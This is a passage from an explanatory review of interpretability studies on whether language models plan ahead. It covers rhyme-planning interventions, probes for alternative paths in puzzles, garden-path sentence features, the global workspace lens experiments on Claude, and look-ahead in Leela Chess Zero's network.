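| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break partway through the network. Copying a single layer at the last word stopped changing the rhyme at around layer 30 of 62, while the effect of copying at the line break rose to 63% by layer 33. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five *attention heads*, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. Passing the other word's information through only these five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, while randomly chosen heads had no effect.

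None of the other 13 models showed a substantial effect at the line break. This includes the largest Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models, even though a probe could decode the rhyme there. These models could still be planning, because information about the rhyme can reach later positions directly from the last word of the first line.

The experiment also can't show whether the rhyme shapes earlier words. Ma and Rui counted only the final rhyme, and their prompts for this test already included the first few words of the second line. They add that the copied information might affect the output only because they inserted it artificially.

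Maar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about position. Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, and in Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads that read from both the last word and the line break accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when attention to either position alone was blocked, but not when attention to both was blocked. Because of this redundancy, an intervention at one position can fail even when the model normally uses the information there.

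Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude result in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A typical prompt has a third line that ends in "about" and a fourth that stops after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words like "out" and injected "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" was 0.46 when it was injected at the final position and stayed near 0.00000005 when it was injected anywhere else.

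The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the "planning site" in Claude. A correction in July 2026 reports that interventions at the line break have no effect in these models. The position where interventions work is directly before the rhyme word, which leaves no words in between for a plan to shape. This fits Nainani and colleagues' definition of improvisation, and they classified Gemma-2-2B's couplet in their study the same way.

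### Why the results differ

Put side by side, the rhyme experiments disagree less than their titles and abstracts suggest.

| Study | Models | Effect on the rhyme | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injected word appeared in 70% of lines | Changed to suit the new word in published examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | New rhyme about as common as the normal one in most models | Led to the intended rhyme more often than chance |
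| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | New rhyme in about 40% of lines at 8 and 14 billion | Changed, but did not clearly suit the new rhyme |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6 to 70 billion | At the line break, up to 63% from a single layer in Gemma-3 27B and little elsewhere | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Injected word became likely only directly before the rhyme | No words left to change |

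The disagreement is partly about where to look for a plan. Maar and colleagues call planning universal in the models they tested because steering works at the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui look for a plan at the line break and find one model that uses it. These findings are compatible because they concern different positions. The last word itself has the rhyme sound, so an intervention there can't easily separate a plan from the model's reading of the prompt. At the line break, the sound must have come from an earlier position, which makes a stored plan more plausible. Even there, a model could store the sound "-ight" without having chosen between "night" and "light".

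The tests of preparation also differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word. With such a strong cue, a slightly better lead-up could easily make no visible difference. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering, so the lead-up was the only cue left. This probably makes their test more sensitive to weak preparation, and could explain why they found some in Qwen-3 models where Hanna and Ameisen found little. It also means that a model can beat chance with fairly little preparation.

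Results depend on the choice of method in ways that nobody has fully explained. Jacopin reports that ordinary steering produced the intended rhyme less than 0.5% of the time in Gemma 2 2B, and at first concluded that finding planning requires a transcoder. The corrected paper limits this claim to the six methods it tried, since Maar and colleagues got steering to work in models of similar size. Experiments with transcoders can also miss relevant features. Hanna and Ameisen identified rhyme features by a rule that missed many of them, so their interventions may have left some of the rhyme information in place.

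Size helps but doesn't fully explain the differences between models. Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models were better at "an" and at rhyme. Yet Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, while Llama-3.1 70B, with nearly eight times as many parameters, doesn't. Maar and colleagues also found stronger effects in models with instruction tuning than in the same models without it. Training data and architecture may matter too, but no experiment has varied them separately. These rates may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

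### One planned word and its rivals

The best cases support the weak form of the deliberation view over short distances. Changing the representation of a later noun changes the article before it, and suppressing "rabbit" changes the phrase leading up to the rhyme. A model that scored only the next token, without representing candidates for later words, wouldn't behave like this. But most of the reliable effects involve only the word immediately before the planned one, and the strongest evidence for whole lines comes from a few examples in Claude.

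None of these results required the model to represent more than one candidate. In the article experiments, Hanna and Ameisen knew the intended noun and searched only for features that matched it. "Someone who handles financial records" also fits "bookkeeper", which takes "a", and "auditor", which takes "an". If features for those words were active too, the search would have missed them. The "accountant" result therefore shows that one noun influenced the article, but not whether others did too.

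The couplet experiment is better evidence of comparison, since features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. But the switch to "habit" can be explained without a comparison. The first line makes every word that rhymes with "grab it" more likely, and the carrot makes "rabbit" more likely still. Once "rabbit" is removed, the network can produce "habit" just because it is the next strongest association. The rhyme experiments so far have changed which words are active, or how strongly, but not how well each would complete the line, so they can't show whether the network assesses that.

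## Whether several continuations are represented at once

The strong form of the deliberation view requires a model to represent at least two candidates in the same forward pass. "Rabbit" and "habit" are such a pair, but they come from a single couplet. To look for candidates more systematically, researchers need tasks whose possible answers they know in advance. Puzzles are convenient because an experimenter can build in a second solution, then check the hidden states for it when the model writes the first. But the text of a puzzle contains everything needed to work out both solutions, so a trace of the second may only reflect the prompt. When a model instead answers a question from memory, the alternatives have to come from the network itself.

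### Graphs with two correct paths

*Internal Planning in Language Models* trains small models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small to find paths through graphs. Node 1 is always the start and node 2 always the goal, while the other nodes get random labels from 3 to 28. Every graph has two correct paths, and the model may write either. With the connections 1–9, 9–5, 5–2, 1–3, 3–7 and 7–2, for example, both "1 9 5 2" and "1 3 7 2" are correct. The graph also contains a decoy such as 1–4, 4–6, 6–8, which is as long as the correct paths but ends at a node other than the goal. The three paths share only the start, except that the two correct ones also share the goal. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, along with some side branches as clutter.

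The question was whether a model that writes one correct path also has information about the other. The researchers collected the hidden states for the whole prompt, before the model had written anything. For a short puzzle these come to about 590,000 numbers. They then trained a separate network to compress all these numbers into one of 256 codes, from which it had to rebuild the hidden states as well as it could. They assigned codes to the short paths in a similar way. By counting how often each pair of codes occurred together, they could estimate the *mutual information* between hidden states and paths:

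$$I(H;P) = \sum_{h,\,p} \Pr(h,p)\,\log_2 \frac{\Pr(h,p)}{\Pr(h)\,\Pr(p)}$$

Here $h$ is a code for the hidden states and $p$ is a code for a path. The result is zero if the two are unrelated. It would be 2 bits if there were four equally likely path codes and the hidden states always determined which one applied. The researchers divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about the decoy, using only puzzles the model solved. A ratio above 1 means the hidden states contained more information about the unused path than about the decoy. The table gives the averages for short paths, with two nodes between start and goal, and for long paths, with four.

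| Training objective | Path length | Information ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Short | 7.60 | 0.92 |
| Next token | Long | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Next two tokens | Short | 6.29 | 0.88 |
| Next two tokens | Long | 1.82 | 0.85 |

For short paths and ordinary next-token training, knowing the code for the hidden states removed 7.6 times as much uncertainty about the unused correct path as about the decoy. We can't tell from the ratio how much uncertainty was removed, since 0.076 bits against 0.01 would give the same figure as 0.76 against 0.1. The code couldn't have removed all the uncertainty about the path, because its 256 values carry at most 8 bits, and specifying one of the 650 ways to fill the two middle places of a short path takes about 9.3. The hidden states themselves may have contained much more information about the path than the code did.

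*Internal Planning in Language Models* takes the drop from 7.60 to 1.45 as a sign that information about the alternative weakens as paths get longer. That may be true, but the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers measured short and long paths differently. For long paths, they averaged the information calculated separately for each node and left out two-thirds of the layers. The comparison between training methods is fairer. On long paths, the model that solved more puzzles also had the higher ratio, which suggests that keeping track of both paths goes along with solving the task. On short paths, the accuracies are too close to provide much more evidence.

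Hidden states that only restated the prompt would carry about as much information about the decoy as about the unused path, because the prompt lists the connections of both. A ratio well above 1 therefore shows that the network had picked out something that distinguishes the correct paths. In short puzzles, this could simply be which nodes connect to the goal. The program that generated the graphs never attached side branches to the goal, so only two nodes connect to it, one on each correct path. A network that registered that 5 and 7 are next to the goal, 2, would have information about the unused path, and little about the decoy, without having followed either path from end to end. In long puzzles, the same fact identifies the last of the four middle nodes, and an average over all four doesn't show whether the network had found the other three.

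Another result from the same models suggests how both paths could have become candidates. In short puzzles, the hidden states for the prompt carried more information about the second middle node than about the first, as they would if the network worked backwards from the goal. In a path-star graph, working backwards produces a single path. Here two connections meet at the goal, so the same method would find both 5 and 7, and the network would have to choose one before writing the first step. This plausibly explains how one forward pass could hold two candidates, but the researchers didn't test it by intervening on the hidden states.

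### When the chosen path reveals the other one

Sion suggests that in such results the researchers' own tool may have learned to reconstruct the unused path from other clues. Sion's experiments on Gemma-4-31B-it, a much larger Google model, show how easily this happens.

Each puzzle describes two possible first moves, A and B. Rules lead from each move through a series of states to a reward, and the model has to answer with the letter of the better move. Sion first checked that Gemma could do this. It solved all 60 two-step puzzles and 48 of 60 four-step puzzles. Three other models, two with about 32 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, got between 55% and 61% of two-step puzzles right, hardly better than guessing. Sion then tested whether a probe could use Gemma's hidden state at the last position before the answer to recover a puzzle state on the branch Gemma had not chosen.

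Sion's original target was the final state of that branch, but in all 300 trial puzzles that state had the smallest reward printed in the prompt. A probe could have identified it from the lowest number alone, which would have looked like evidence that the model represented an abandoned path. So Sion moved the target to the second of the four states on the branch.

Sion preregistered the main test, fixing the probe and the criteria for success before looking at the test data. The puzzles came in pairs that differed only in the unchosen branch. For each puzzle, the probe chose among six candidate states, and it had to be right on both puzzles in a pair to succeed. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while independent guesses would succeed on about 2.8%. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but not the hidden states, reached 19.5%.

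This failure was due more to the probe than to Gemma. The probe tried to recognise each candidate by the vectors that the model assigns to the candidate's label before any processing, regardless of context. In later checks, such a probe couldn't reliably identify states even when the prompt gave them explicitly. However, a linear probe on the same hidden states recovered the model's own choice 97% to 100% of the time.

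Sion then represented each candidate by the hidden state at the place in the prompt where its label appears. The new probe identified the unchosen state in both members of about 69% of pairs. However, the puzzles had only two states at the second step, one on each branch, so a probe that can tell which one the model will choose can identify the unchosen one by elimination. A control that did this was right on 82% of pairs. The 69% is therefore no evidence that the network had information specific to the unchosen branch.

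This problem is smaller for the graphs with two correct paths. Knowing that the model will write "1 9 5 2" still leaves 24 possible labels for the nodes of the other path, and any label that can be ruled out for that path can also be ruled out for the decoy.

### A test with matched puzzles

To prevent elimination, Sion built pairs of puzzles in which the unchosen branch splits into two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Swapping two rules reverses which continuation leads to the reward, but doesn't change the better first move, the text of the chosen branch or the set of labels.

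In the most informative version, the swapped rules come late in the prompt, after the places where the probe reads the two candidates. Earlier positions can't use later tokens, so the hidden states there are identical in both puzzles, which Sion verified bit by bit. A probe that used only these hidden states and the model's choice would give the same answer for both puzzles and be right in at most one. To do better than 50%, it needs information from the hidden state just before the answer.

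The probe was right 52.1% of the time across 141 groups of related puzzles. Chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large about 18% of the time ($p = 0.18$), so this isn't a detectable effect. The same probe passed two sensitivity checks, identifying the first state of the chosen branch among twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy and that branch's continuation with 75.6% accuracy.

Sion had planned to count the pairs in which the probe was right on both puzzles, and to treat any rate clearly above a chance level of 25% as a success. But an uninformative probe that always gives opposite answers to the two puzzles will be right on both in half the pairs. Such a probe met the original criterion in every simulation, so Sion replaced the criterion before collecting these data.

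When the swapped rules came early in the prompt, accuracy rose to 70.3%. The network then processes the rules before it reaches the candidates' labels, so the hidden states at those labels can reflect the difference. Those states don't seem to account for the whole result, since controls without the hidden state from that particular puzzle's final position reached at most 51.7%. However, Sion made this comparison only after seeing the data, and it doesn't show what the final hidden state contributed. The model may have worked through the abandoned branch, or it may have kept a general description of the rules that a probe could combine with the candidates.

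The 52.1% result does not prove that Gemma had no representation of the unchosen continuation. Its 95% interval runs from 48.0% to 55.7%, so there could be a small real effect. Sion estimated that a further test with 600 groups of puzzles would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed, and decided against running it. The probe also needed many training examples. With about 220 training puzzles, its accuracy on the easier sensitivity check was only 39%, less than half of what it eventually reached. If the unchosen continuation is harder to read than the chosen one, detecting it might take even more examples, a different kind of probe, or another position in the prompt.

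Gemma may also not have needed to keep the route, because it only had to write a letter, and that requires only the information about which move earns more. In the earlier puzzles, a linear probe could read the difference in reward quite accurately. A model could therefore evaluate both branches and drop the intermediate states before the last position. The small models in the graph experiments had to write out every node, so keeping the labels was much more useful to them. Their unused path was also as good as the one they wrote, whereas Gemma's unchosen branch was the worse option. The experiments differ in so many ways that their results don't contradict each other.

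### Questions with several answers

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) examines how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct respond when asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. The prompt doesn't contain the answers, so the network has to recall something suitable before each one, and it also has to avoid repeating itself.

Yan and Jia considered two ways a network could do this. It could first identify the answers it has already given and then recall only a new one, or it could recall all the answers each time and remove those it has used. To find out which, they applied the logit lens to what each attention and MLP layer adds to the hidden state at the last position, rather than to the whole hidden state.

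The second account fitted better. When asked about China, both models answered Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. On average across such questions, attention in the middle layers first copies information about the subject, here China, to the last position. From the middle layers on, the MLPs raise the logits of all three answers, whichever of them comes next. From about layer 28, attention lowers the logits of any answers already given, and the MLPs lower them further. So before writing "Shanghai", the network promotes "Beijing" a second time and then suppresses it, in a single forward pass.

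To check that the network uses these parts of the text, Yan and Jia added noise to the tokens of either the subject or the earlier answers. They then restored the output of selected layers to what it would have been without the noise. At the most influential points, this changed the probability of the right answer by about 0.55. They also blocked attention from the last position to the earlier answers and compared the MLPs' output with and without it. The MLPs used the earlier answers to suppress repetition and, more surprisingly, to help promote new answers. Separate parts of the network don't seem to handle promotion and suppression, because the attention heads that promoted answers more often also tended to suppress them more often.

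The text before the first answer mentions no Chinese city, so the alternatives "Shanghai" and "Guangzhou" must come from the network's parameters. This is an advantage over the graph puzzles, where a probe might be recovering information from the prompt. The result also shows more than a logit-lens ranking alone, in which some word always comes second, because the model goes on to write the second and third words here.

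The evidence covers less than the phrase "all answers" suggests. Yan and Jia tracked only the subject and the three answers that the model eventually gave. They didn't track a fourth Chinese city or a French one, so we can't tell whether the model also promotes other correct answers, or cities in general. They also kept only the cases in which all three answers were correct. For Llama, this left 122 of 168 countries but only 261 of 2,077 artists and 1,285 of 8,790 actors, partly because the marking was very strict. They measured only the first token of each answer and used a single wording of the question for each model and topic.

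The finding also has a more basic limit, which is that promoting "Guangzhou" at the first step makes it a candidate for the next word but doesn't mean the network has reserved the city for third place. Any model that gives several next words a reasonable probability has to raise their logits somewhere. The finding shows that the network does so by recalling several answers together and then removing those already in the text. This is a simple kind of selection among candidates, because it doesn't compare how good the answers are.

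*Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026) describes a modified version of Qwen3-8B-Base that produces several streams of hidden states and predicts the next token from the last one. Applying the model's scoring step to the earlier streams gave a wider spread of likely tokens than applying it to the last. The paper concludes that the earlier streams keep more alternatives open. But the spread could equally be wide because the earlier hidden states don't yet favour any particular token, and the measurement doesn't distinguish this from several well-defined candidates.

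### Two readings of one sentence

If a comma follows the words "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed, but if "was" follows, "the bill" begins a new clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the press". Linguists call sentences like this one *garden-path sentences*, because most readers follow one reading and then have to revise it. Psychologists have long argued over whether people consider one reading at a time or several in parallel.

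Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, asked the same question about Pythia-70m, a very small open model, and the larger Gemma-2-2b. They compared the probability of a comma or full stop, which fits the reading most people adopt first, with the probability of "was". They also removed the ambiguity by changing the verb, since "reject" needs an object and "arrive" can't take one. Both models generally adjusted their probabilities in the right direction. With "signed" they preferred the comma, but after "The guitarist knew the song" they preferred "was".

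Hanna and Mueller then searched for the sparse features that most influenced this preference. In Pythia, they found 65 for sentences like the one about the politician and 155 for sentences like the one about the guitarist, and labelled them all by hand. Many features in the lower layers responded to a single word, such as "the". Some features in higher layers marked grammatical roles. One responded to object nouns, which is consistent with a comma coming next, and others responded to subject nouns, which is consistent with "was" coming next.

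On ambiguous sentences, features for both readings were active in Pythia's upper layers. Their average activation was between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of the features in each group were active. Both groups must have been active together in at least some sentences, because if only one group were active in each sentence, their average active shares couldn't add up to more than 100%.

Changing the features also changed the output. For the politician sentence, Hanna and Mueller switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and moved the signal for the end of the clause back to "signed". This made "was" the more likely continuation in Pythia. The opposite change made a full stop the more likely continuation after "The guitarist knew the song", while changing the same number of random features did nothing. The effect also appeared across nearly 8,000 further sentences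 of each type, and similar changes reversed which continuation was more likely in Gemma-2-2b.

A second test had a similar result but is weaker evidence. Hanna and Mueller trained probes on sentences with known grammar to identify the relation between the verb and the last noun. In every layer except the last, the probes assigned some probability to both readings. But a probe can split its probability for reasons unrelated to what the network represents, so this result doesn't by itself show that the network represents both readings.

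In this case, the network represents two interpretations of the input, not two candidate continuations. "The bill is the subject" doesn't single out any later word, because the sentence could go on with "was", "had", "went" or many others. The features also do more than restate the prompt, since the words so far don't settle which reading is right. The two readings are hidden causes of the kind that the inference view describes. The result goes further than the belief-state experiments on language models in one way, because researchers could find separate features for the two readings and strengthen one at the expense of the other.

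The features don't fully explain the model's preferences. Together they reproduced only 20% of Pythia's preference in the guitarist sentences. In the politician sentences they produced about three and a half times the real preference, probably because the search missed many features that push the other way. Hanna and Mueller also say it is unclear whether the models have any mechanism that represents the two readings as competing or selects between them. Subject features could raise the probability of "was" while object features raise that of the comma, without any part of the network representing that only one reading can be right.

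They tested whether Gemma keeps both readings of an ambiguous sentence and switches to the second when the sentence rules out the first. They gave it sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled, and asked whether the boy fed the chicken. Gemma answered 71% to 83% of such questions correctly, depending on the type of sentence. If it had switched between readings, its answers should have depended on the features for those readings. But those features barely overlapped with the ones behind the answers, and changing them had little effect on accuracy. Many of the features that did affect the answers favoured "yes" or "no" regardless of the sentence, and some were most active on phrases such as "of course".

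## Whether candidates are compared or one simply wins

When features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active in the same forward pass, the line can end with only one of them. The network could choose by *competition*, in which each candidate's score reflects how strongly the preceding text supports it, and the highest-scoring candidate tends to win. Or it could use *evaluation*, in which the score also depends on what would follow from the candidate, such as how the finished line would read. Evaluation would still require some way for the best candidate to win, so the two differ mainly in what determines the scores.

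One formula covers both. Let $a_c$ be how strongly the text calls for candidate $c$, and $v_c$ an estimate of how well things would go if $c$ were chosen:

$$p(c) = \frac{e^{a_c + v_c}}{\sum_k e^{a_k + v_k}}$$

In pure competition, every $v$ is zero. If $a$ is 2 for "rabbit" and 1 for "habit" (invented numbers), "rabbit" wins with a probability of 0.73. If the network also estimates that "habit" would make a better line and gives it a $v$ of 2, "habit" wins with a probability of 0.73 instead.

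If candidates simply compete, researchers should be able to change the choice by strengthening or weakening one of them. The same is true if the network evaluates candidates, but it must then also represent something about what comes after each one before the choice is settled. Damaging that information for one candidate should make that candidate less likely, even if its own representation stays intact.

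A preference for good candidates doesn't by itself show that a network evaluates them. A chess player may like to attack two pieces at once with a knight because this usually wins material, without checking whether it does in the current game. Training could give a network many such preferences, all of them part of $a$.

### Naming one item from a category

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports or countries, and then name it in one word. They used fourteen categories and compared how the Jacobian lens and the output distribution ranked ten possible answers just before the model answered. The two rankings usually agreed closely, especially in later layers.

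Competition would produce this pattern, with several candidates at different strengths and the strongest most likely to be output. But the lens measures how hidden states affect later output, so some agreement between its readings and the model's output is built in.

The interventions are stronger evidence. The swap of soccer for rugby was one of many in which the researchers inserted an item from outside the model's ten most likely answers. The inserted item reached the top five in 88% of trials. They also derived a direction for each concept without the lens, from the model's hidden states when someone asks about that concept. They split each direction into a part that lens directions could reproduce, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

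The answer depends on how strongly each sport is present along a small set of word-like directions. But any sport is an acceptable answer, so the task gives the network nothing to evaluate.

A second task shows that the model doesn't always write the word it represents most strongly. The model read a description that implied a word without naming it, then had to name either the thing described or something else in the same category. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues took 63 items where the model succeeded under both instructions and removed the lens direction for the implied word. Removing it late in the network, between about 75% and 92% of its depth, made the model less likely to write the word under either instruction. After they removed it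 earlier, between 38% and 54%, the model could still write the implied word when asked to, but it failed to avoid the word about five times as often. Removing the direction for a different concept from the same category had a clearly smaller effect.

In those earlier layers, the representation of "France" helps keep "France" out of the answer. This takes more than letting the strongest candidate through, but it doesn't require evaluating the candidates. The network could simply lower the score of whatever matches the description, much as Llama and Mistral lowered the scores of cities they had already listed.

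In another experiment, the model read a history of choices between A and B that ended with A, followed by a statement that the latest result had made it happy or sad. It then had to choose again with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strongly present. Swapping the two sets of directions reversed the choice in both versions. The choice therefore depended on an outcome, but it was a past outcome stated in the prompt. A learned link from "sad" to "switch" would produce the same result without any estimate of what A or B would bring next.

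### Inputs mixed from two countries

In *global workspace theory*, a neuroscientific account of consciousness, a person becomes aware of something when the brain makes it available to many of its specialised systems at once. This happens through *ignition*, a sudden, all-or-none amplification of one interpretation. A stimulus at the threshold of awareness should therefore usually produce either a full response or very little.

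Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar effect by blending two countries into one input. In a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the vector for the country's name with a mixture, $(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\, e_A$, where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the usual input vectors of two countries. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer they measured how far the hidden state $h$ had moved from where it would be for pure B towards where it would be for pure A:

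$$s = \frac{(h - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\|h_A - h_B\|^2}$$

This share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers it rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so the hidden state was about as mixed as the input. From about 38% of the way through the network onward, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly from one to the other at some threshold value of $\alpha$.

An average can hide what happens in single trials, so they also examined the most evenly balanced mixtures one at a time. In early layers, most trials were near 0.5. By about halfway through the network, the part of the hidden state along lens directions was close to one country or the other in most trials. The rest of the hidden state was often still in between at that point, and split the same way somewhat later.

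The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who have worked on global workspace theory for decades, discuss these results in the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* In the first draft, they wrote that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" and proposed showing a model stimuli of graded strength to check whether its response at the threshold splits into two groups across runs. After researchers at Anthropic added further analyses, Dehaene and Naccache noted that ambiguity in the early layers does give way to an all-or-none representation of one possibility. They still list the lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference from the brain, where ignition starts about a quarter of a second after the stimulus and feeds back on itself.

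This is good evidence that the network can select sharply between two alternatives. But the alternatives are two versions of a word in the input, so the network is determining which country it has read, not what to write next. Blends of two countries also never occur in training, so moving such a vector to the nearest familiar one may be closer to correcting an error than to making a choice, as when a listener hears a mumbled sound as one word or another. Gurnee and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which the middle layers of language models responded to blended inputs with stable regions and sharp boundaries.

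Networks don't always resolve ambiguity like this. In Pythia, features for both readings of "After the politician signed the bill" stayed active in the upper layers. Pretraining also discourages a model from settling on one continuation where writers differ, so selecting this sharply among continuations would make it worse at predicting text.

### Room for more than one candidate

If candidates compete for limited space in the network, holding one should make it harder to hold another. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on two things at once. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, both appeared in the lens, and at tokens where one was present, the other was present 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if neither affected the other. When the model instead had to concentrate on one concept and work out $3^2 - 2$, the concept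 and the result shared a token only 9% of the time, against an expected 29%. The result also came near the top of the lens in only 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model did the calculation alone.

Two words can therefore be present side by side with little interference, but a calculation seems to crowd out other content. If that holds more generally, representing several candidates would take little of the model's capacity, while working out the consequences of each would take much more. This is speculative because the experiment used only one sort of calculation, and its result was a word that the lens can detect. An estimate of how well "habit" would suit a line might not correspond to any word.

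### Text continuation without the word for its language

Selection among word-like representations may matter less for ordinary writing than these experiments suggest. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with a question and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states at the question. The model's answer about the passage's language changed to French, and its example of a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every report of the language and inference from it, and left continuation and the detection of intruding sentences largely unchanged.

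The word "Spanish" was about equally visible in the lens in all of these tasks, so its presence didn't mean that the network was using it. Someone looking only at the lens could easily have concluded that the model wrote in Spanish because "Spanish" had won.

In a related experiment, Claude kept a running count of the characters in a line, but almost no number words appeared in the lens while it continued a passage. A swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When asked how long the line was, the model said 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65.

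Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every position had a similarly uneven effect. Next-token predictions for ordinary text mostly stayed the same, but the heaviest version of the removal cut the model's accuracy to near zero on questions that need an unstated intermediate step. The model also became much worse at writing sonnets. This fits with the couplet in which swapping "fight" for "light" changed the words before the rhyme, so continuing a text doesn't always bypass these directions.

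For most prose, then, the next token doesn't seem to depend on a choice among the words that the lens can read. The network could still weigh candidates in some other form that neither the swaps nor the removals would affect. But the deliberation view is somewhat less plausible for everyday text if the best available evidence for candidates comes from directions that the network can largely do without when predicting such text.

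### The order in which the top tokens settle

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, found that the top-ranked candidates for the next token tend to settle in order of rank in GPT2-XL, an older open model with 48 layers. They applied the logit lens at each layer and recorded when the token in each place stopped changing. On 60,000 tokens of news text, first place settled earliest on average, followed by second, third, fourth and fifth. In one example, "toy" held first place from layer 44 onward, "ball" held second from layer 45, and "ribbon" held third from layer 46. If the model compared two candidates until late in the network, one might instead expect first and second place to stay unsettled together.

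"Looking Beyond the Top-1: Transformers Determine Top Tokens in Order" proposes that the network settles its top candidates for the next token one at a time, in order of rank, and that something like a switch moves it from one to the next. A simple classifier could tell from a hidden state alone which of the top five ranks the network was settling, with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers also tried to trigger the switch directly. At two positions in the same text the model predicted "artist", but the prediction settled at layer 25 in one case and layer 40 in the other. When they copied the hidden state from layer 25 of the first into the second, "artist" settled there at once. Across 200 such pairs, states copied from before the prediction had settled almost never had this effect.

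On this account, the second-ranked token emerges only after the top-ranked token is fixed, so the two would not compete in the final layers. But the same order appeared, more weakly, down to the fourth-ranked token in a copy of GPT2-XL with random weights. The classifier reached 86.1% accuracy on that copy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. An untrained network hasn't learned which tokens are likely to come next, so much of the order must come from the architecture or from how the researchers measured it.

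Part of this order follows from how rankings work. If the second token overtakes the first, both places change at the same layer, so second place can hardly settle before first place does. Scores further down the ranking also tend to be closer together, so small late changes can reorder them more easily. The copied state already had "artist" in first place, so a switch isn't needed to explain why it stayed there.

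The tokens ranked below the first also contain useful information. When the top token was wrong, the second was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it was still changing at the last layer. Lioubashevski and colleagues take this as a sign that early-settled runners-up result from real computation. Another explanation may be that some texts are easier, so the network both settles early and has a good second guess. Either way, the ranking compares only next tokens, and it doesn't show whether the text that could follow each token affected its rank.

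### Looking ahead in chess

The clearest case of evaluation within a single forward pass comes from a network that plays chess. The program Leela Chess Zero normally searches through many lines of play, guided by a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies that network alone. It takes a position and returns a probability for every legal move, and even without search it has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token.

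The researchers wanted positions in which the best move is hard to spot at a glance. Out of 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning first move, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The first move gives away a knight and works only because it leads to checkmate on the third move, counting each player's turn as one move.

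If Leela's choice of first move depends on the third move, changing the network's information about the third should affect that choice. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that altered Leela's output a lot and the weaker network's very little. They then copied the hidden state at one square from the altered board into the forward pass on the original. The table gives the average effect at layer 10 and shows how a reduction of that size would change the probability of a move that started at 50%.

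| Square copied from the altered board | Reduction in log odds of the best move | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Where the third move lands | 1.88 | 13% |
| Most influential of the 61 other squares | 0.55 | 37% |

The second row leaves out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which both matter for obvious reasons. It shows the largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle, so a typical one had an even smaller effect.

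A single attention head carries much of this information from the third move's square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting one of its attention weights, the one linking those two squares, to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. A probe modelled on this head predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

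The most direct test of evaluation examined what the third move would achieve. Some of Leela's attention heads follow the way a particular piece moves, including 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, these heads could work out what the rook attacks from there. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked them from passing information from its landing square to any square except the one it came from. The network could still represent the third move but had trouble working out its consequences. In 60% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the best first move by at least 1.5. Doing the same to heads for other pieces, or to a random square, had little effect.

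This result is close to what would be expected if the network evaluates candidates. It favored a candidate move less because it could no longer compute what the move led to. A fixed preference for certain kinds of moves would explain the result much less well, because the intervention changed neither the first move nor the current position.

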